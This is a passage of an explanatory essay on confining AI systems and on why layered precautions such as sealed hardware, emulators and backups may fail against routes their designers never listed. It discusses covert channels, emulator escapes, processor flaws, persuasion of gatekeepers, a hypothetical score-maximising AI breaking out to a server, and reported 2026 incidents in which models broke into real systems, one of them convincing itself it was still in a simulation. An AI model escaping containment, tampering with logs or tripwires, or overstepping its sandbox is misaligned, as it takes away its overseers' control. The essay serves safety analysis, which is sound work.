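# Why layered precautions around a confined AI may still fail against unanticipated threats

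## What a confined AI is and what the argument claims

AI confinement, or AI boxing, means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through channels the confinement's designers chose. The system inside is called a confined AI or boxed AI. Usually the only channel is text. An operator types a question and reads the answer, and the system has no internet connection, machinery or other way to act. A confined AI that only answers questions is called an Oracle AI.

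A system far better than people at medicine or engineering would be worth consulting even if nobody trusted it to run a laboratory, and an Oracle seems to offer its advice while leaving the decisions to people. An Oracle might also be easier to make safe than a free-acting AI. Stuart Armstrong, in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, points out that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each write different values into a free-acting AI before calling it safe, but all of them could agree that a safe Oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. This shorter specification leaves less to get wrong, though it's hard to say how much less. "Answers accurately" doesn't settle which truths to mention, and Armstrong grants that an Oracle could steer people through the content of its answers.

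Few writers trust confinement alone to contain an AI, mostly because the AI might persuade someone to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a confined AI over text chat while other people played gatekeepers, who stood to gain $10 if they kept him in. He persuaded them to let him out in three of five games. This is weak evidence about how often people yield because, according to the discussion forum LessWrong, the gatekeepers had approached Yudkowsky themselves and the text of the games is not public. But some people evidently do yield, even to an opponent with only human ability, which is why there is interest in adding further precautions.

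### From leaking programs to boxed minds

The term "confinement" comes from computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data to its owner. An obvious leak is a file that the owner can read later. Less obviously, the program could encode a few bits in the bill for its services, or vary its load on the machine in a pattern that a second program detects. Lampson called paths like the varying load, which nobody meant to carry information, covert channels.

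Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, later applied the question to superhuman minds. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine such minds with rules or physical barriers and use their results safely. Vinge (1993) replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". He imagined a person locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters who are no less clever but think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that within some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would think of "helpful advice" that incidentally led to release. Almost two years pass for the prisoner during each minute outside, so the masters would have a few minutes to spot the trick. Vinge also expected that any rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine weaker than unrestricted rivals, which competition would then favour.

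In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter scheme, the "leakproof" singularity, in which people develop the AI inside a simulated world that nothing can leave. He found this unattainable because a simulation is useless unless someone observes it, and observing it lets information out. Information also leaks in, because the design of the simulated world carries hints about its builders. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would, but he still recommended virtual worlds for earlier, weaker systems because he considered this safer than giving them bodies. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) took up the problem and proposed a confinement protocol meant only to delay the harm while people enjoy some of the benefit.

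*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviews the available precautions for an Oracle, which fall into three groups. Capability control restricts what the AI can do, learn or say, for instance by denying it any moving parts or limiting its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Motivational control shapes the AI's goals so that it has no inclination to do harm. Checks and balances are meant to catch misbehaviour early. For example, operators might verify a random sample of the AI's answers, or put one question to several differently built Oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie succeeds only if all of them happen to tell the same lie.

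Armstrong thought capability control was useful and already fairly well understood, and that checks and balances were too uncertain to rely on. He saw the most room for improvement in motivation control, where a complete solution would make the other precautions unnecessary. Some recent work also focuses on motivation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the older Oracle proposals as attempts to contain a fully formed superintelligence, and proposes instead to train a predictor that never develops preferences.

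### Four layers around one machine

Suppose a laboratory has built an AI that may be much more capable than the laboratory's staff, and wants it to answer 1,000 questions. The staff run the AI in an emulator on a sealed computer, back everything up each night, and finalize all the questions before switching the AI on.

The sealed computer is shielded against signals and has no network link or machinery to control. It is meant to leave the screen as the only physical path to the outside. The emulator is software that imitates a computer, so an AI that breaks out of its own program ends up in the imitation instead of the real machine. The backup lets staff restore an earlier state after something goes wrong, and the fixed list stops the AI from drawing its operators into a conversation.

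Each of these precautions is a layer that should hold if the others fail. Security engineers call this defence in depth. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) recommends it for testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), because a system of human ability or more might discover flaws in any single component. In the paper's design, the AI can attack an outer layer only after it has broken the layers inside it. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy think this approach can go "a considerable way" towards solving the containment problem in practice.

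All four layers in the laboratory limit either what the AI can do or how long any damage lasts. None of them affects what the AI is trying to achieve. The layers guard against very little if the AI does not want to leave, but they are the only thing preventing its escape if it does.

To judge whether the layers are enough, the staff need a threat model, which lists what could go wrong and what an adversary can do. Theirs might include radio signals, a bug in the emulator, corrupted files and a persuasive conversation. Each threat on the list has a layer to deal with it, and if the tests go well, the staff may feel they have finished.

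### The argument in steps

The case against relying on such a stack runs as follows.

1. The designers test each layer against a threat model.
2. The designers drew up the threat model themselves, so it contains only threats that they thought of.
3. A system more capable than the designers may find a route out that is not on the list.
4. One such route is enough for the confinement to fail.
5. So layers that are sound against the list need not make a sound whole.

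Let *R* be the set of all existing routes out, and *L* the subset that the designers listed. Good tests establish that at least one layer blocks each route in *L*, but safety requires the same for each route in *R*. The first implies the second only if the list is complete or the layers also happen to block every route missing from it. The layers may well block some unlisted routes, since a thick wall stops many things its builders didn't have in mind. But the staff have no comparable evidence about those routes, because the tests covered only *L*.

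A "route" here must get the AI past every layer. A bug in the emulator does not free the AI if the computer running the emulator has no network link, so the fourth step requires either a chain of flaws or a path that bypasses several layers at once. Such paths exist in realistic designs. Babcock and colleagues diagrammed the possible attacks on their own sample architecture and found two in which the AI gains high-level control through its ordinary outputs, without breaking the virtual machine.

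The claim that the list will be incomplete is older than any worry about superintelligence. Lampson held that a trustworthy supervisor program must enumerate every channel and then block each one. He thought the number of channels was large but finite, but doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. He offered his own six examples as "the full range of possibilities which I have been able to think of". In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy defines covert channels as the ones the designers did not anticipate. One of his examples is an AI that signals in Morse code by controlling the processor's cooling fan. Designers can add this example, or any other published one, to their threat model, which makes the argument awkward to illustrate and also rather hard to refute by patching the examples.

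The argument depends mostly on its third step, the claim that a more capable system may find what its designers missed. Writers often support this claim by imagining a less capable species trying to confine a more capable one. Since 2026 they can also cite agents that escaped an isolated test environment at OpenAI.

### "May fail" and "must fail"

The conclusion of the numbered argument is that layered confinement may fail. Several of the writers cited above made stronger claims. Chalmers thought escape was nearly certain for a superintelligence that wanted it, and Vinge thought confinement was impractical in principle.

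The boldest claim of this kind is mathematical. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses computability theory, the study of what algorithms can decide. Suppose a procedure could determine, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm people. If we took an arbitrary program and added a harmful act to be carried out when it finishes, the procedure would also determine whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so no procedure can detect harm in all programs either. This limit applies to a procedure that must work for every possible program, and it gives no reason to think that the laboratory's confinement will fail. The laboratory has one program and one narrow channel, so its staff could still determine whether that program is harmful, or could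 block certain outputs without predicting anything.

*Containment Verification* (2026) shows why "must" is too strong. It describes a software layer between an AI and the outside world, with a machine-checked proof, written in the programming language Dafny, that the layer lets out only what the policy permits, whatever action the AI takes. The proof doesn't rely on a list of attacks, so a cleverer AI gains no advantage within that interface. The AI could still get around containment through a channel that nobody modelled as an action, such as a cooling fan, or do harm through an answer that the policy permits. Either could happen despite a correct proof, though nothing guarantees that such a gap exists or that the AI would find it.

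### Why a confined system might look for a way out

An unlisted route matters much less if nothing is searching for one. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) asks why such a capable AI, if it existed, would not act in the world directly or try to modify its containment. There are two main explanations of why it might do either.

One is that the AI has goals of its own. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It should try to avoid being turned off, because it can't play chess while off. His *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that more computing power and money for chess books would improve the robot's play, and that copies of itself in different places would protect it against loss. Confinement would interfere with all of this, even though the robot cares only about chess.

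Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the underlying idea that some things, such as survival and resources, are useful for almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) formalizes this idea using decision theory and finds some truth in it. But it finds that the idea has limited predictive value, because an observer who doesn't know an agent's final goals often can't tell which options would give it more power. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

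Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. Money would serve many of Thorstad's aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This is a good objection to the claim that a confined AI *will* try to escape. It is a weaker objection to the numbered argument, which requires only that the AI might try. Thorstad is also disputing a much stronger thesis, that many artificial agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Escaping a test environment requires far less indifference to others. The evidence that an AI might try to escape is also no longer purely theoretical, since Bengio and colleagues cite a growing number of experiments in which AI systems deceived people, acted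 to preserve themselves or resisted shutdown.

The other explanation does not assume that the AI wants freedom. Babcock and colleagues imagine a highly capable AI whose sole objective is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. It explores the game thoroughly and finds bugs, which to the AI are as much a part of the world as running and jumping. Human players have already used such bugs to run arbitrary code inside the game, and the AI could do the same to set its score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number the score field can hold. But if the software around the game copies the score into a larger field before showing it to the AI, a higher score is possible. So the AI looks for flaws in that software too, and ends up running code on the server. There it might learn of the internet, with its vast computing resources and all the other games of *Mario* with low scores. At each step the AI does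 what its training rewarded. The same could happen in the laboratory if a better answer to one of the 1,000 questions required more computing power than the sealed machine has.

Bengio and colleagues hope to design a predictor to which neither explanation applies. Their training process never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, and they prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. One stage of the design, which separates what people have claimed from what is true, has requirements but no finished algorithm yet. Designers who have to confine a system today can't assume that it is disinterested.

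## Sealed hardware and emulation layers

The sealed computer is the outermost of the laboratory's four layers. A more cautious laboratory might also put it in a bunker with thick walls and one guarded door. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) classify a very inaccessible site as "heavy containment", their term for measures that developers could trust even against a superintelligence but that make the AI much harder to develop and use.

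### Dumb barriers and smart barriers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's rule for physical precautions like these is that simpler barriers are safer, because a sufficiently clever AI might defeat a sophisticated lock by cleverness alone, but not a concrete wall.

Unlike a wall, a smart barrier such as an electronic lock, a monitoring program or a human guard responds to what the AI does, letting some actions through and blocking others. Its designers therefore have to show that it blocks every harmful action. They don't have to examine particular cases for a wall, because it blocks everything the AI might do.

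If every barrier were like this, nobody could get an answer out of the AI. At least one has to be selective, and in the laboratory that barrier is the screen and the staff who read it. The rule is still useful because it keeps the number of selective barriers small. But even concrete is dumb, with *f* constant, only for the *x*'s its builders considered. It stops people and vehicles, but it conducts heat and some sound, and the computer's power cable has to pass through it.

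A seal also depends on the people who maintain it. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that developers may create unintended connections to get around technical problems. A misunderstanding can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company believed its models had no internet access, but the test machines, which an outside firm provided, were connected. Neither firm noticed until July 2026, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had broken into real organizations' systems. Although these machines were not in a bunker, the same mistake could happen in one, so someone other than the person who set up the equipment has to check that it has no network link.

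### Three kinds of channel

Lampson's confinement problem is how to stop a program from leaking a customer's data to the program's owner. He sorted the possible leaks into storage, legitimate and covert channels, and all three have counterparts in the laboratory.

A storage channel is anything that the confined program can write and an outsider can read, immediately or later. Files are the obvious example, but others are hard to recognize. Many systems prevent two programs from using the same file in conflicting ways. A program could therefore send a bit, without changing a file's contents, by holding the file open or leaving it closed. A second program could read the bit by trying to use the file. Lampson credits this example to A.G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. In the laboratory, storage channels include the disks and any device with its own memory.

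Legitimate channels are outputs the confinement has to permit. Lampson's example was the bill, which the program's owner had to see. An Oracle AI's legitimate channel is its answer. Lampson thought restricting the form of the bill could reduce the hidden information in it to a few bits or tens of bits, and proposals to restrict an Oracle's answers rely on the same idea.

A program can use the load it puts on a shared machine as a covert channel, though a second program can observe that load only through a lot of noise. Error-correcting codes can still get a message through reliably, as long as the program has some effect on the load. Weakening that effect only slows the message down, and slow channels can still matter. At one bit per second, a program could send out about 10,800 characters of text in a day.

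Lampson considered total isolation, a rule that the confined program may not call any other program. He judged it "quite impractical" on the shared computers of 1973, where even reading from a disk involved the supervisor. A sealed computer comes much closer to it, since no other customer's programs run there. For channels that remain, Lampson proposed masking. The customer decides in advance what the confined program will put into each channel, and the supervisor enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. The laboratory could do something similar by running its cooling fan at a constant speed and releasing every answer at a fixed time.

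Masking can hurt performance. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seems to slow the system unreasonably. Lipner considered giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, so that it can't detect delays caused by other programs. He was unsure whether this could work, because users also have a sense of time from outside the system. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Designers can mask a channel or limit its rate only if they have identified it.

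Covert channels are probably less dangerous to the laboratory than they were to Lampson's customer. The customer's adversary was a person outside who knew the code and was waiting for the message, whereas a newly confined AI has no such accomplice. Making a fan click in Morse code achieves nothing unless somebody hears the clicks and understands them. However, the listener may not need to understand much. Babcock and colleagues point out in their 2017 guidelines that an action that releases the AI, such as plugging something in, can look harmless to a non-expert.

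### The evolved radio

Physical paths can also carry information into a system, and an experiment with ten transistors revealed one that its designers had not considered. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted a circuit without one.

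Layzell used an "evolvable motherboard", on which a computer controls a grid of electronic switches to connect transistors in different ways. An evolutionary algorithm chose the settings by trying many candidates, scoring them, and making new ones by combining and randomly altering those that scored best. The computer set up each candidate on the real board and measured its output. Transistors are very unlikely to start oscillating by chance, so early trials that rewarded only oscillation gave the algorithm no promising candidates to improve. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise.

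Of 20 runs, 10 produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Layzell found with an oscilloscope that some circuits also scored well without oscillating steadily. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Each test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

A radio receiver needs an aerial. The experimenters had not provided one, so the circuits used the printed wiring on the circuit board, connected to an open switch. Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped working when the experimenters unplugged the oscilloscope, because current had been flowing to ground through it. Others oscillated until a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was unplugged. When restarted, these circuits worked with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in their original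 order.

The algorithm varied the switch settings at random and kept whatever scored well. Nothing in it represented radio waves or aerials, or directed it to find them. The scores depended on all the physical properties of the tracks and switches. The designers had considered only a few of these properties, treating the tracks as wires and the switches as simply open or closed, as engineers normally do. Bird and Layzell concluded that a search of this kind may exploit any physical characteristic that can influence the circuit.

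They also argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmers have to specify in advance which outside influences exist. When they simulated the successful oscillators, the circuits did not oscillate, even though the simulation included all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical circuit. Designers who assess a sealed computer from its diagrams face the same limitation.

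This experiment supports only limited conclusions about a confined AI. The circuits received signals, but Bird and Layzell don't report that the circuits sent any. The algorithm could reconnect the transistors, which an ordinary program can't do to the computer it runs on. The laboratory's shielding would also have blocked the radio waves. The soldering iron is more worrying, because its influence arrived through the power supply despite extensive filtering, and a sealed computer needs power too. Information could leave by the same cable without any rewiring, since a computer's power draw depends on what it is computing. Babcock and colleagues suggest that an AI could adjust its computation to shape a graph of its power use.

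### What an air gap leaves undone

Suppose that the seal is perfect and nothing leaves except through the screen. The staff still need to trust what they see on it. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues listed six requirements for a container in which developers could test an AI:

- It should prevent unintended input and output. This covers the internet and radio interference, but also the remains of deleted files on a disk.
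- It should protect the log files and debugging information, so that a programmer who inspects the AI sees the computation it actually performed.
- It should support reliable checks, including "tripwires" that shut the AI down if it goes somewhere it shouldn't. The AI should not be able to remove these or examine them in detail.
- It should make runs reproducible. The same inputs and the same random seed should give the same result, so that developers can repeat strange behaviour and study it.
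- It should allow a secure reset of the hardware after each test. In particular, the AI must not be able to rewrite firmware, the low-level software stored in devices.
- It should isolate tests from one another, so that experiments running at the same time can't communicate.

An air gap, meaning no physical connection to other networks, mainly helps prevent unintended input and output. It does not protect the logs from tampering. This is a serious omission in a container for testing, because an AI that could falsify its results might lead the staff to conclude that it was safe and release it without its having to break the seal. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six requirements, though they believed that developers could build it from existing techniques and a few new components.

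### Virtual machines

The next layer in, the emulator, is meant to meet several of these requirements. Emulation layers take three forms. A virtual machine imitates a computer. A simulated world imitates surroundings in which the AI can act. Nested worlds place one imitation inside another so that the AI can't be sure which level is real.

A virtual machine uses features of the processor to run one operating system inside another. The inner system appears to have a whole computer to itself, while the outer system, or host, controls what its disks and network connections really do. An instruction-level emulator also imitates the processor in software, which is much slower. In both cases, the code that imitates the hardware can have faults.

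In 2015 the security company CrowdStrike found one such fault in the emulated floppy disk drive of QEMU, an emulator that several popular virtualization products relied on. The fault had existed since 2004 and could let an attacker leave the virtual machine and run code on the host, according to Help Net Security's *11-year-old VM escape bug opens host machines to compromise*. Matousek (2015) explained in *VENOM, don't get bitten* that virtual machines were exposed even if their owners had never configured a floppy drive. Hardly anybody still needed one, so a laboratory that listed the devices it was using would have left out the faulty one.

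Nobody had seen attackers use the flaw when CrowdStrike disclosed it, and some competing products did not have it. Matousek also noted that other restrictions on the host might limit the damage, which supports using layers. An AI that escapes a virtual machine usually gets only the access it would have had without one, but it can get more if the emulator has greater privileges. In Matousek's worst case, the attacker gains full administrative control of the host. A designer who adds an emulator should therefore check what the emulator itself is allowed to do.

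The floppy drive was one case among many. Babcock and colleagues examined the major virtualization and sandboxing products and found that every one had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years. New ones were appearing often enough to suggest that many more remained undiscovered. They thought it was probably feasible to fix all the flaws that people can easily find, but gave no reason to expect any product to withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence. AI has since become good at finding such flaws. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, called a new general-purpose model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Designers can use such models to repair an emulator before they rely on it, but this may not be enough if the confined AI is better at finding flaws than the models that checked the emulator.

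AI systems are also awkward to run in a virtual machine because they usually need graphics processors, and often many computers at once. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that graphics processors had very complex firmware and shared memory with the host, but lacked the protection mechanisms of ordinary processors. Their drivers, the programs that operate them, need low-level access to the hardware. So a virtual machine that is useful for AI research may need a larger opening to the host than one running a web server. The guidelines suggest checking and limiting the commands that pass through this opening, which would make it another smart barrier.

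### Simulated worlds and social questions

A virtual machine restricts what the AI can reach, and a simulated world is meant to restrict what it knows as well, since an AI that does not know an outside world exists has no reason to look for a way there. Babcock and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the weaker one, the AI observes and acts in a virtual environment with few clues about the real world, as when an AI learns to play Atari games. In the stronger one, the AI's own computations also take place inside the virtual world, and the designers have a theoretical guarantee that even a full description of that world would reveal nothing significant about ours. Babcock and colleagues doubt that such a guarantee is achievable.

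How well the disguise works depends on what the staff want to ask. An AI that looks for mathematical proofs needs mathematics, and one that designs alloys needs some physics and chemistry. The designers could give either one a world with no sign that people exist. The staff's choice of questions would still give the AI some information about them, though perhaps not much. A question about a disease, for example, would reveal something about their bodies.

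Suppose some of the laboratory's 1,000 questions are about how voters would react to a new tax, or what terms two hostile governments might accept. The AI needs accurate knowledge of humans to answer these well. If the designers supply real records, the AI will learn about a species that builds computers, runs software in simulated environments and worries about AI, and it can compare this description with its own situation. If the designers make up a different species, the AI may remain deceived, but its answers will be about the made-up species.

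The designers could also supply real records with the revealing parts removed, but they would have to recognize every revealing part, and what remained would have to make sense. A history of modern banking that never mentioned computers, for example, would have noticeable gaps. Removing more material makes the disguise safer but the answers worse, and the designers can't easily tell when they have removed enough. The 2017 guidelines describe a similar conflict for researchers who want an AI to learn human values, since information about what people want is also useful for manipulating them. Babcock and colleagues thought that some selection of the data might be enough for learning values without enabling manipulation, but they did not identify one.

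How long an AI can be kept from discovering that its world is emulated depends largely on how much it can infer from a few clues. The guidelines report a disagreement about this. Yudkowsky speculated that a superintelligent mind could work out much of how the world works from very little data, whereas Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, argued that knowledge has to be built up gradually through a great deal of observation. If George is right, an AI in a carefully edited world might not discover the truth for a long time. For a language model, the disagreement hardly matters, because its training text already contains descriptions of computers, simulations and people who want to confine AI.

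An AI that realizes it is in a simulation still has to escape from it. The designers can no longer rely on deceiving the AI, but the emulator may still work as a barrier.

### Nested worlds

Nested worlds are meant to keep some of the benefit after the AI realizes that simulations exist. If it breaks out of one world, it enters another that also looks real. It can never be certain that it has reached the real world, so it might behave well at every level in case somebody is watching.

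The strength of this deterrent depends on what the AI stands to lose. Suppose there are *n* levels that look alike, only one of them is real, and the AI considers itself equally likely to be at any of them. Acting against its operators gains it *G* at the real level. At any other level it costs the AI *C*, because the staff notice and shut it down. On average, acting is worthwhile if

*G*/*n* > *C*(*n* − 1)/*n*, or more simply *G* > (*n* − 1)*C*.

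With ten levels, the gain has to be more than nine times the cost. This could deter an AI that values its continued operation. But an AI that expects a reset after its next answer anyway may have almost nothing to lose, and if the cost is zero, no number of levels will deter it.

The assumption that all levels look alike also favors the designers. A simulated computer can't do more computing than the machine it runs on, so each world has to be smaller or slower than the one around it. An AI that breaks out and finds much more computing power has some evidence that it has moved to an outer level.

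Doubt about what is real can also make an AI less careful. The models in the incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026 had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, and they mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. One model, Claude Mythos 5, recognized early that what it was planning would be wrong on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and went ahead. An older model continued in all four of its runs after recognizing that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped when it reached that conclusion.

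Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. The three incidents involved three different models, so they are not a controlled comparison, and none of the tests used nested worlds. But the incidents do show a problem with using nested worlds. Some AIs might hold back only when they believe that the consequences are real, and nested worlds are designed to weaken that belief. The same uncertainty could restrain a hostile AI that fears detection and mislead a well-meaning one that has got out by accident. The designers would need to understand the AI's motives to know which effect to expect, but they are relying on confinement partly because they don't understand those motives.

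### What an isolation proof covers

Every emulator runs on hardware. An AI in the innermost of ten simulated worlds still switches real transistors and uses real electricity, and any flaw in the processor can affect all ten worlds.

Designers can try to eliminate errors from the software by proving it correct. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can access). In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved that the microkernel can divide a computer into partitions and prevent information from flowing between them except where a stated policy allows it. The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, and a computer checked every step.

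In the simplest case, the policy allows nothing to flow into a partition *p*. Let *s* and *t* be two states of the whole system that look the same to *p*, although other partitions may contain different data. Let *s*′ and *t*′ be the states that follow when the system runs on from each. The proof then establishes that

if *s* looks the same as *t* to *p*, then *s*′ looks the same as *t*′ to *p*.

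So *p* learns nothing about the other data. This holds for any sequence of instructions, even if the attacker knows the kernel's code and all the programs above the kernel are malicious and cooperate. Within these limits, the designers do not have to list possible attacks.

The work also uncovered channels that people had missed, some of which surprised developers who had worked on seL4 for years. One arose because the kernel deletes an object only when no partition has access to it, so a deletion in one partition could reveal something about another. To prevent this, Murray and colleagues restricted how users may set up the kernel, and then had to prove that the restriction was sufficient. According to seL4's own description, its proofs also rule out whole classes of common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a memory buffer. The floppy-drive fault was an error of this kind,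 and a comparable proof about the emulator's code would have exposed it.

But a proof about software needs a model of the hardware. The seL4 proof shows that the partitions are isolated if the processor behaves like the model, but it doesn't show that any actual processor does. Murray and colleagues acknowledged this, and also excluded timing channels, in which one program learns about another from how long operations take. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that the proof of confidentiality assumes the hardware model includes every relevant information channel, and adds, "We know this not to be the case."

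In 2018 researchers disclosed two groups of processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work can leave measurable traces. A program could use these traces to learn data it had no permission to read. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) showed that this violated the assumptions behind many standard methods of separating programs. The affected processors, from Intel, AMD and ARM, were in billions of devices.

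seL4 was affected too. Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis* (2018), by the research group that develops the kernel, reported that it needed a patch against Meltdown and was vulnerable to a Spectre attack. By then, processors with such flaws had been on sale for about two decades. The theorem was still true, since it had never covered timing. The group also thought that seL4 might have some protection against one variant of Spectre, because its programmers had avoided a certain feature of C to make the proof easier. They called this benefit "entirely coincidental". It would be an example of a layer blocking a route that nobody had listed.

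It is debatable whether anyone had anticipated these flaws. Lampson had described timing leaks in 1973, and the 2013 proof explicitly excluded them. A careful reader of that proof would have known that timing leaks were possible, but could not have known how much these particular processors would leak. Designers can list timing channels as a threat without knowing how serious they are.

The laboratory would be less exposed than most users, because Meltdown and Spectre let programs read data, and reading the host's memory doesn't get an AI out of a computer with no network link. But the AI could learn from that memory that its world is simulated, or where the tripwires are. Trustworthy Systems also warned that an attacker who can read protected data may later find a way to change it.

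These flaws are difficult to remove because they result from the methods that make processors fast. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), by researchers at Google, describes the leaks as "not mere bugs" and finds no comprehensive software fix. Partial fixes have sometimes proved inadequate. Ubuntu's *VMSCAPE* (2025) reports that researchers at ETH Zurich found gaps in existing protections against one form of Spectre. On certain processors, a malicious virtual machine could still threaten the memory of the program that manages it on the host.

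A more thorough solution would extend the proof to timing. *Time Protection* (2018) identifies shared hardware as the underlying cause of timing channels and argues that operating systems should isolate programs in time as well as in memory. According to Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, this requires either giving each program its own share of a processor's internal memory, or clearing that memory before the next program runs and then waiting until a fixed time, so that the length of the clearing reveals nothing. The Intel-compatible and Arm processors that earlier researchers tested had no way to clear some of this memory, so some of the channels could not be closed.

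Sison's group and ETH Zurich now have an experimental processor with the missing features, and the group is working on a proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks on such hardware. The proof will depend on a more detailed hardware model than the one from 2013, and someone will still have to check that the processors match that model.

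## Backups and resets

The seal and the emulator are supposed to stop the AI from doing harm. A backup helps only after the harm is done, and only if the harm is to something the staff have stored. If the AI scrambles the laboratory's answer files, the staff can replace them with last night's copy, but that won't help if one of the files has already gone to another company.

### Save, detect, choose, restore

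To undo a fault, the staff have to save a good state, notice later that something is wrong, work out which saved state is older than the fault, and load it. A mistake at any of these steps can make the backup useless.

The saved copy has to be complete, and the AI must not be able to alter it. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of a year's investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, that ransomware groups now attack victims' backup systems and delete copies from cloud storage, so that the victims have to pay or rebuild. Kutscher recommends separating backups from the organization's main login system and using storage that nobody can change afterwards. The laboratory could do this with write-once disks on a shelf. A second machine that continuously mirrors the first would be a poor substitute. Google's *Data Integrity* points out that such a mirror also copies every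 mistaken deletion, probably before anyone can step in.

A change to a few records is much harder to detect than the loss of a whole database. Google reviewed 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the most difficult ones involved slight corruption or deletion discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went into use. A subtle error in one of the AI's engineering answers might similarly go unnoticed until someone built the design.

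To choose a good state to restore, staff need to know when the fault began, which they usually learn from logs. Kutscher describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that remained in some networks for nearly 400 days. Organizations that kept their logs for the standard 90 days couldn't tell how the attackers had got in. Damage also spreads as later work copies or builds on the bad data, so staff may have to restore different files to different dates.

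Finally, the restore has to work. Google warns that a recovery process can break unnoticed long before anyone needs it, so it trusts only a complete rehearsal. Rehearsal helped in February 2011, when Gmail lost a significant amount of user data. Google had practised such a recovery many times, and it restored more than 99% of the data from tape within the time it had estimated. Keeping backups on tape also helped, since a fault in the software that runs disks is unlikely to damage tapes.

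Even a perfect restore replaces only what the staff backed up. The BRICKSTORM malware often survived reboots and standard clean-up. Altered firmware in the laboratory could similarly survive a restore of the disks, which is why Babcock and colleagues wanted developers to be able to securely reset the container's hardware.

### A fault older than every copy

Suppose the staff make a backup every night and keep each one for 14 days. If the AI tampers with the emulator on day 0, they delete their last clean backup on day 13. If they discover the tampering on day 30, their oldest backup dates from about day 16, so every backup they have contains the tampered emulator.

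A clean copy survives only if the staff keep each copy for longer than a fault goes undiscovered. Backing up every hour instead of every night would not have helped, because it changes neither how long the staff keep copies nor how long a fault goes undiscovered.

A 30-day delay is not unusual. Kutscher reports that intruders in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, so an organization that kept copies for 14 days would have had no clean one in about half of these cases. The median for espionage was 122 days. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would be more like the spies than like ransomware groups, which reveal themselves when they demand payment. Discovery can also be slow without deliberate hiding, as with the April break-in that Anthropic found only in July.

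The staff in the example could easily solve this problem by making one copy before they switch the AI on and never deleting it. They would then have a clean emulator on day 30, although they would have to redo or recheck a month of answers. But this doesn't work if the fault came from the AI's training, because the first copy would contain it too.

### GitLab's unusable backups

In one night in January 2017, GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, discovered the faults in its several backup methods. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the company ran its main database on one server and kept a continuously updated copy on a second. Heavy load that evening caused the second server to fall behind, and engineers had to empty it and copy everything across again. When the copying program appeared to hang, an engineer decided to clear the second server's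 data once more, but ran the command on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped it after a second or two, by which time it had deleted about 300 gigabytes.

The engineers then turned to their backups:

- The second server could not take over, because they had just emptied it.
- A program was supposed to save the database to Amazon's cloud storage every day, but the storage was empty. The program was version 9.2 and the database was version 9.6, so each attempt had ended in an error.
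- GitLab took daily snapshots of entire disks for some of its servers. It had never turned these on for the database servers because it assumed that the other methods were enough.
- Another kind of snapshot did work. Its purpose was to supply realistic data to a test system, and the latest automatic one was almost 24 hours old.

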